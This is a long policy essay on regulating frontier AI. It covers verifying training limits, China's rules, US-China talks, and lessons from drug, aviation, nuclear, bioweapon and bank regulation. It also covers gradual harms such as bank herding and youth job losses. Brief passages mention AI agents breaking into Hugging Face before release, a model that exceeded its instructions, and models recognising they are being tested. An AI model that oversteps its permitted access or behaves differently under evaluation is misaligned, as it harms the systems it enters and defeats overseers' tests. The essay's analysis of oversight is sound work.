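Koonin is right that satellites would miss the training run in his example, because a load of 2.5 megawatts doesn't stand out in an ordinary commercial data centre. The run is also too small to reach either legal threshold. But the company renting out the chips would know that a customer had spent $11 million. His remark that a credit card and a cloud account are enough applies much better to modifying an existing model than to training one from scratch.

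The argument fails for the largest training runs. The biggest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. A 400-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as 300,000 American homes, and its substations and cooling equipment show up clearly in satellite photographs. Builders, utilities and planning officials know about the site long before it opens, but they can't see what the chips are doing. The same building could be training a model or answering customers' questions, so Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting still holds for the computation itself.

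The chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States already uses this supply chain to restrict China's access. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It targets the sort of rented cluster that Koonin describes, but the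 exemption leaves much to the American companies' own checks on their customers.

### Verifying an international limit

A treaty that limited training, or halted it, would need a way to find out what the chips in a large data centre were doing. Shavit (2023) proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it is working on.
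2. The owner keeps enough information about every training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock.

Inspectors could detect a large forbidden run by checking only a sample of a country's chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. If the run uses only 1,800 chips, the chance is about 16%. Both figures assume that the country has declared all its chips and can't forge the records, and no government has yet shown that it could guarantee either.

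A limit on the very largest training runs therefore looks verifiable if countries let inspectors in, but a limit near the EU's threshold would be very hard to police. Efficiency gains would gradually shrink the runs that need limiting, making them harder to police too. At a threefold improvement each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold every 2.1 years, so a run that once needed 40 megawatts needs only 4. A treaty might have to lower its limit repeatedly, with less for inspectors to find each time. It would also do nothing about weights that people had already downloaded. A training limit could probably delay dangerous systems by several years at most, which could be enough if researchers used that time to learn how to control them.

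Export controls may be making it harder to count China's AI chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. He has an obvious interest in saying that American policy is working. But if he is right about China's aims, Chinese factories will make a growing share of the country's chips, and nobody outside China will have sales records to count them.

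### What China requires of its developers

China requires a security assessment before a public launch, which neither American nor European law demands for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company whose service could influence public opinion must register its model and show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these requirements into detailed test criteria covering 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices, but a model could pass all these tests and still help someone make a pathogen.

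China's rules on more severe dangers are mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 leading companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release, and five others joined when the industry updated the pledge in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have published a voluntary model safety framework with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

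Officials do seem to be paying more attention. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two of them high-risk, partly because of how often they helped non-professionals produce complete attack code. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make catastrophic-risk tests and safety frameworks compulsory. Regulators already review public services before launch, so they would only have to ask different questions. Internal use would need a separate rule, since the current assessment covers only public services.

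Most other countries are less prepared. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that most had institutions in place but were weaker at evaluating models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They warn against treating the sample as a ranking. A country with no frontier developer has less need of its own testing staff, though it may well host a data centre that a foreign developer rents.

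### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither announcement mentions any limit on what developers may build.

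On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could modestly improve coverage, because a Chinese regulator that knew how to run a good test for hacking ability might start requiring one. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but public reports don't make clear whether it took place.

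In between, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding resembles the narrow agreements Koonin favours, on uses where neither side gives up much, and it does not regulate any commercial model.

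After the summit, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. The two statements are compatible if he means that each country should write its own rules, but the second suggests he would not readily accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

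Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Parallel national rules would need much less trust than a limit on training, since each government would be checking its own companies. Each would also know that the other could make exceptions.

The talks could easily stall. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. The AI dialogue runs through the same trade channel as that dispute. Open-weight models are another likely point of friction. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which gives it a reason to resist limits on publishing weights.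 Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", which is plainly an exaggeration, given that OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether one market's rules apply elsewhere

A country can sometimes regulate developers well beyond its borders, because a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to happen with parts of the EU's law, especially among large American companies.

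Rules about the model itself are the most likely to protect people outside the place that made them. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a European duty to assess a model's risks or protect its weights from theft also benefits people in Brazil. OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to satisfy both the EU and California. Rules about the service spread less readily, because a company can switch on a filter only for users in one country or keep a product out of Europe. Europeans are then safer from misuse by their neighbours but no safer from an attacker elsewhere, since a pathogen or computer worm released abroad could still reach Europe.

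Models can move between countries more easily than companies can, since an open-weight model can be running abroad within hours of its release. How many dangerous systems the rules cover may therefore depend less on where developers are based than on whether the countries that host large data centres will regulate what people run there.

### How to tell whether coverage is changing

The most direct way to measure coverage would be to choose a fixed dangerous task, such as breaking into AISI's simulated network, and track what share of the models that can do it come under a frontier law. Suppose five models can do it now and all are covered, but in two years 40 can and only 12 are covered. Coverage would have fallen from 100% to 30% with no change in the law. Early warnings would include the first model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to complete the task, or a fall in open-weight models'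 lag on cyber tasks to a month or two.

Wider coverage would show in official decisions. The Commission might designate a model below its threshold, or California might replace its revenue test with one based on research spending. In China, the clearest sign would be if the assessment that services must already pass included a compulsory test of whether they help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The incident channel will have proved useful once one government warns the other about a dangerous model of its own, especially one it could have kept secret.

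## Do regulators act on what they know? The record in other dangerous technologies

Even when the rules cover a dangerous system and tests identify it, a regulator still has to decide to stop it. The EU gained the power to order a frontier model off the market only in August 2026, too recently to show how often AI regulators will act. Regulators of drugs, aircraft, nuclear material and banks have faced that kind of decision for decades. Biological weapons are a useful comparison because they are banned but no inspectors check compliance.

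### Drugs

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, the American drug regulator, thought the evidence of its safety was poor. The law gave the agency at most 180 days to refuse a drug, so she kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 180 days. She did not yet know that thalidomide harms unborn children. More than 10,000 children were born with defects in the 46 countries that had approved the drug because their mothers had taken it.

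Kelsey could act on a doubt because the company had to show that its drug was safe. Anthropic's October draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Under a rule like that, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale in the United States.

The law allowed the company to give the drug to doctors for trials, which officials barely supervised. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts about 20,000 trial patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 who later reported having deformed infants. Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* puts the number of American victims at 12. Either way, the harm to Americans came from use before approval, the same stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

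Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the time limit on its decisions.

The best-known estimate of how much the amendments reduced the number of new drugs comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall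 to the amendments.

He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. Part of his evidence came from hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs. In their first year on sale, drugs introduced just before the law took 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14% outside hospitals. Three years later the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the share outside. Peltzman concluded that the committees had been slow to adopt good drugs, and that few of the drugs had been useless.

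Peltzman also thought the law did little to separate good drugs from bad ones, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data. His own figures give some reason to doubt this. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as doubtful or poor value, but only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. If those shares held for all new drugs in each period, doubtful drugs fell by about 79%, from 7.4 a year to 1.5, while effective ones fell by about 51%, from 29.6 to 14.6. Peltzman put the risk that the difference in shares was due to chance at about 7%, which was too high for him to accept the difference as real. But the difference is what one would expect from a filter that stops most bad products and many good ones.

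Critics have found other weaknesses in the estimate. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that fall to changes in demand, but he fitted his model to only 15 years of data. The productivity of British drug research also fell in the 1960s, though by less, which suggests the American law was not the only cause. The paper also leaves out safety, the reason most people wanted the law. The Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to attempts to settle whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected too many.

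Drug officials have a strong reason to act on bad news. If they approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and can sue, but a patient who dies waiting for a good drug seldom knows it exists. This probably gives drug regulation a high action rate and many false alarms. More money and clear deadlines can reduce delays in approval, as the reforms Abiri describes did after 1992.

### Aviation

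Early jet travel was dangerous. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing figures of more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. The worldwide rate was 0.11 in 2025, down from 0.27 in 2024, according to International Civil Aviation Organization figures cited in Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*. The older and newer figures cover different sets of aircraft, but the improvement is well over a hundredfold.

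A single year's figures can still mislead. The airline trade body IATA (2026) reports that two crashes, one in India and one in Washington, caused more than 77% of the deaths on board aircraft in 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out the Indian crash, which killed 241 people on board, because officials had not yet classified its cause. Boeing's total for the year is 67 deaths on board, and including the Indian crash would raise it to 308.

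Better engines and radar account for some of the long improvement in safety, and nobody can say exactly how much regulation contributed. But regulators and airlines have had many accidents to learn from, most of them not fatal. Boeing counts 306 accidents between 2016 and 2025, of which 31 were fatal. In ten of the 36 accidents in 2025, the tail struck the runway on landing and nobody was hurt. Werfelman also credits confidential reporting schemes, which let pilots and mechanics describe mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden until they caused a crash.

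The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice despite this system. Its new software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a faulty reading led to the crash of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, which killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a similar failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed another 157 people.

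The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, but it lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By 2016, Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of that work on the 737 MAX, including the flight controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes information that did not reach the regulator under this arrangement. In a 2012 simulation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.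 In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who responded said they felt "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote that account, which acknowledges that some of the conduct broke no rule. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, also criticised the relationship, concluding that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again.

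The FAA's main problem before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash was that it did not know enough, but after the crash it knew a good deal and still did not ground the aircraft. It issued a directive to airlines on 7 November 2018 and finished an analysis of the risk on 3 December. According to FlightGlobal, the analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the flaw was not fixed. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

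The FAA may have thought it had time, because fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying by then. If each has a working life of 30 years, the agency's estimate implies only about a 1% chance of another crash within 14 weeks. One happened in that time, so the FAA had probably underestimated the danger. But even on its own figures, this one flaw would have added about five fatal crashes a decade to a worldwide total of around 31. That should have been enough to ground the aircraft until Boeing fixed the flaw.

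China, the EU and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. When several authorities can stop the same product, people depend less on the one closest to the manufacturer. The EU could likewise block American AI models, at least within its own market.

Reform came slowly. The Transportation Department inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all, but Fierce Sensors reports that the agency's deadlines for some ran to the end of 2025, more than six years after the second crash.

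### Nuclear technology

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. Plutonium suits this kind of accounting because, unlike software, it cannot be downloaded, and the IAEA assumes that a first bomb would take about 8 kilograms.

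Iraq accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors mainly checked what Iraq had declared, and they discovered the secret programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency's members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

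In North Korea, the main failure was in acting on the danger, not in detecting it. In 1992 the inspectors' chemical analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the matter to the United Nations Security Council. A 1994 deal froze the main reactor, but the deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after the agency's report. The inspectors had no power to close a reactor, and the governments that could have used force feared a war.

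Still, President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of this, but inspections also helped, by making secret programmes slower and riskier.

Reactor licensing raises a different problem, because strict rules can cause deaths by pushing utilities towards a more dangerous source of power. An American utility needs a federal licence to build and run a reactor, and critics say that strict and changing requirements made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead. A widely used estimate for European coal plants is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate replacing it with coal would cause nearly 200 deaths a year, or about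 4,000 over 20 years. UN agencies predicted roughly the same number of eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

The estimate is alarming, but it does not show how many reactors the rules prevented. American utilities also cancelled orders because demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973 and borrowing became expensive. Coal plants with modern filters kill fewer people than the estimate implies. Weak safety rules can also reduce the amount of nuclear power, since one accident may close many plants. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, which was protected against waves of about six metres. It did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the tsunami of March 2011. Japan then shut down all its reactors and burned more gas and coal.

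A nuclear regulator answers for reactor accidents but not for deaths from coal smoke, so it has little reason to ask whether one more requirement is worth the delay. An AI regulator responsible only for AI accidents would have the same bias, and might hold back a model that could help people find software flaws or design drugs.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

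The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention. While the treaty was coming into force, the Soviet government set up a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover for a much larger weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth by 1980 but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible.

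A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw much evidence of weapons work, which their hosts denied. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 20 years after the treaty banning such weapons was signed. Countries later negotiated an inspection system for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial secrets.

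The convention banned the whole Soviet programme but stopped almost none of it, because there were no inspectors to detect a breach and the Soviet Union could veto any response. A treaty against dangerous AI would be similarly weak if it relied on each government's word. The convention may still have discouraged other countries by attaching shame to the weapons it banned, but nobody can measure that effect.

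### Bank capital before 2008

Bank regulators had far more staff and information than the convention had, but they still missed the build-up to the financial crisis. An international agreement reached in Basel in 1988 required banks to have capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. Company loans counted at full value, ordinary mortgages at half, and the debt of most rich countries at zero.

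From 2002, American regulators let banks count highly rated mortgage securities at 20% of their value when calculating how much capital they needed. A bank with $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it exchanged them for $100 million of top-rated securities made from similar mortgages, it needed only $1.6 million, and a 1.6% loss would wipe out that capital. Banks therefore had a good reason to accumulate whatever the rule treated as safe, and they could do so legally.

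The ratings came from private agencies paid by the sellers of the securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. In July 2007, the British bank Northern Rock announced that it would raise its dividend by about 30% because regulators had approved its new method of calculating risk. Less than two months later, its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

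Consumer groups and a Federal Reserve governor raised concerns about risky loans years before the mortgage market crashed. In 1994, Congress had given the Fed the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed did not adopt broad rules until July 2008. During the boom, banks were profitable and more people were buying homes, so a regulator who intervened would have had to stop something popular based on a forecast.

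A compute threshold could have the same effect. It treats smaller models as safe, much as the Basel rules treated top-rated securities, so danger may build up in the models just below it. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay their own auditors, which resembles how rating agencies were paid.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Where regulation has worked well, most of the same four conditions have been present. The table gives a rough judgement for each case.

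| Case | Small failures to learn from | A product inspectors can examine | An independent regulator | Firms that gain from public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Many | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Aviation | Many | Yes | Weakened by delegation | Yes |
| Nuclear inspections | Few | Yes | Independent, but cannot enforce | — |
| Biological weapons | Mostly secret | With difficulty | None | — |
| Bank capital before 2008 | Few until the crisis | Poorly | Too trusting of banks and ratings | Only partly |
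| Frontier AI in 2026 | Many for hacking, few for biology | Partly | Rarely | Partly |

AI developers had many small failures to learn from in 2026, but nearly all of them were in computer security. There has been no comparable series of small engineered pandemics. Aviation investigators publish what caused a crash so that every airline can respond, while much of what METR learned at Anthropic remains private. Lessons about AI also go out of date faster, because a frontier model may have a successor within months, whereas the 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

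An AI model is in one respect easier to examine than a drug, because testers can copy it, run it thousands of times and give it dangerous tasks without endangering a patient, provided they contain it properly. But engineers can load a wing until it breaks and understand why it broke, whereas they have no equally good theory of why a model behaves as it does. A model, unlike a wing, may also recognise that it is being tested.

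Independence is the weakest of the four conditions in the United States, where federal testers need the companies' consent. The EU's AI Office does not need consent, but it has few staff. Governments could make testing more independent fairly quickly, since this takes money and legislation rather than a scientific discovery.

Public trust gives AI companies a reason to be careful about failures their customers would notice. After the 737 MAX crashes, airlines could buy from Airbus, and the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. OpenAI had similar reasons not to sell GPT-6.1, a model that exceeded its instructions. The incentive is much weaker for biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be customers.

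These differences suggest that regulation has a reasonable chance of reducing hacking with commercial models, if officials become more independent of the companies. For engineered pandemics, regulation would have to work without most of the conditions that helped in aviation.

### Why the record may flatter regulation

Drug and aviation regulation are natural examples because both have lasted and improved. People rarely study a licensing scheme that a government abandoned after two years, so the familiar cases are a selected sample. They also come from industries in which early disasters were survivable. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, with 30,434 deaths on board, an average of 47 per accident. That average is just under the number in California's definition of an AI catastrophe. Aviation regulators learned from hundreds of failures of about that size, but regulators could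 not learn that way from a technology whose first serious failure killed millions.

Most of the strong rules also came after people had died. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, the United States first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962 a drug tragedy again led the government to strengthen the FDA, according to the Neal Museum at West Virginia University. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. The IAEA gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and governments tightened the Basel banking rules after the financial crisis.

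Thalidomide is a slightly more hopeful case, because most of the victims were in other countries and Congress acted anyway. Peltzman doubts that the amendments would have passed without the scandal. But Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much for drugs that did not work, and his bill was already before Congress when the news broke. That is why a scandal about an unsafe drug produced a law requiring proof that drugs are effective. If Congress legislates in a hurry after an AI disaster, it will probably start from bills already in circulation, including ones that have no chance of passing today.

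## Job losses, market instability and other harms that build up gradually

The banks that accumulated mortgage securities before 2008 mostly did so within the rules, and no single purchase caused the crisis. Disruptive harm from AI could build up the same way, and even a regulator with perfect tests might then find no dangerous system to stop.

### How safe models could cause a crash together

Suppose 20 banks each have €5 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, including €10 billion of the same corporate bonds. Each bank uses an AI model to manage its risks. When markets become volatile, the model recommends selling €2 billion of the bonds, which is sensible for a bank that wants to be more cautious. Assume every €1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%.

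If one bank sells, the price falls by 1% and the bank loses about €90 million, or 1.8% of its capital. If all 20 banks sell on the same day because they bought their models from the same supplier, the price falls by 20%. Each bank then loses about €1.8 billion, or 36% of its capital, and those losses may lead the models to recommend more sales.

A regulator that tested any one of these models would see a prudent sale and a small loss, and would be right to approve the model. The danger comes from how many banks use the same model, which a test of the model can't show. If the banks used five unrelated models, and at first only the four banks using one of those models sold, the price would fall by 4% and each seller would lose about 7% of its capital. Some of the other banks might buy.

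Investors have done something similar without AI. In the 1980s, many American funds used portfolio insurance, which meant automatically selling share futures as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, and the official inquiry partly blamed those sales.

### What the Systemic Risk Board's advisers recommend

The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In a report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, list 11 features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or more severe. They put these five first:

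- AI systems are so complex that users and authorities struggle to monitor them;
- a few companies supply most of the technology, so a failure at one could affect many institutions;
- institutions that use similar models end up with similar investments and react to shocks in similar ways;
- good results in calm periods lead people to trust AI too much and take more risk;
- faster trading makes a fall in prices harder to stop.

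A problem lower on the list is that models learn from past data, which makes them poor at predicting rare events. If banks train their models on data from the same calm years, they might all underestimate the same danger. Cecchetti and colleagues based the ranking on their own judgement, and they say the ways finance uses AI are still poorly understood.

Most of their proposals would adjust powers that financial regulators already have. Banks might have to hold more capital and more assets they can sell quickly. Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, might have to cover more markets. Central banks might have to lend faster and to more kinds of institutions. Funds would tell customers when AI chooses their investments, and supervisors would get more staff, more computing power and, ideally, AI systems of their own. In a later summary, Cecchetti and colleagues recall that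 supervisors relied too much on the industry's assurances about complex derivatives before 2008.

These measures can work even if nobody knows which model is causing the trouble. If each of the 20 banks had €7.5 billion of capital, each would lose 24% of it in the same crash instead of 36%. A circuit breaker set at a 7% fall would pause trading after €14 billion of sales. The pause would help only if the banks used it to find buyers or overrule their models, since otherwise the sales would resume when trading did.

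Extra capital also doesn't stop banks from using the same model. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that addressing concentration and uniformity may require going beyond current bank rules. They raise the idea of giving AI suppliers "skin in the game" by making them share the losses their products help cause. The law would first have to make clear who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a loss.

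### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The paper ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

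Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it to help with their own work. That pattern makes AI a more plausible cause. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for other differences between occupations. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

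| Differences allowed for | Estimated gap, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Both of these and interest rates | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

The last range includes both no effect and a gap as large as the original one. It is also unclear whether to adjust for education. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

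The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes new employees harder to supervise and train and so gives companies a reason to prefer experienced ones. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

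The effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring are hard to separate because both affect largely the same office jobs. The occupations that AI can help with most are usually also the easiest to do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Remote work fits the timing better, because junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work could also explain the results of *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper that uses US government data. It finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the parts of the economy most exposed to AI. It also finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, but few companies could have reorganised their work around it that quickly.

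Remote work may also have made it easier for AI to replace junior staff. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine can read. If so, a study that controls for remote work will attribute some losses to remote work that would not have happened without AI. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects from AI, and their data end in 2025.

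Unemployment figures look less alarming than the payroll records. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government household survey from June to August 2026 and found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the conclusion. Reporter.gr gives the summer rate as 7.3%, and TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3% to 7.8% for summers since 2022.

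This is compatible with a 19% gap in exposed jobs. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the payroll data, so an 11% fall in those jobs reduced young workers' total employment by about six points, but growth in other occupations offset about four of those points. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

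Together, the studies are good evidence that young people find it harder to get office jobs exposed to AI, but weak evidence about how much of this is due to AI.

### Which existing rules apply

Rules on AI at work mostly govern how employers make decisions about individual people. California bans dismissals decided by an AI system alone, so a manager has to take part. The manager can still dismiss the worker, and the ban does not apply to a company that stops hiring.

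The EU's duties for high-risk AI cover software that ranks job applicants or helps decide on promotions and dismissals. From December 2027, employers that use recruitment software will have to assign people to supervise it, and suppliers will have to manage risks such as discrimination. These protections are useful to job applicants, but a company can meet every requirement and still cut its graduate intake from 100 to 50.

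Finance has a similar gap. The AI Act treats software that judges whether a person can repay a loan as high-risk, but it does not list the models that banks use to trade bonds. Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that current AI rules focus on protecting individuals and may not do enough about systemic risk. California's law on frontier models doesn't fill this gap either. A market crash could cost far more than $1 billion, but the law's definition of a catastrophe does not list selling bonds as one of the acts it covers.

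### Tools that act on the total

A government can use a tax to discourage automation without classifying any use of AI as dangerous. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for such a tax using a model in which workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every company in the sector.

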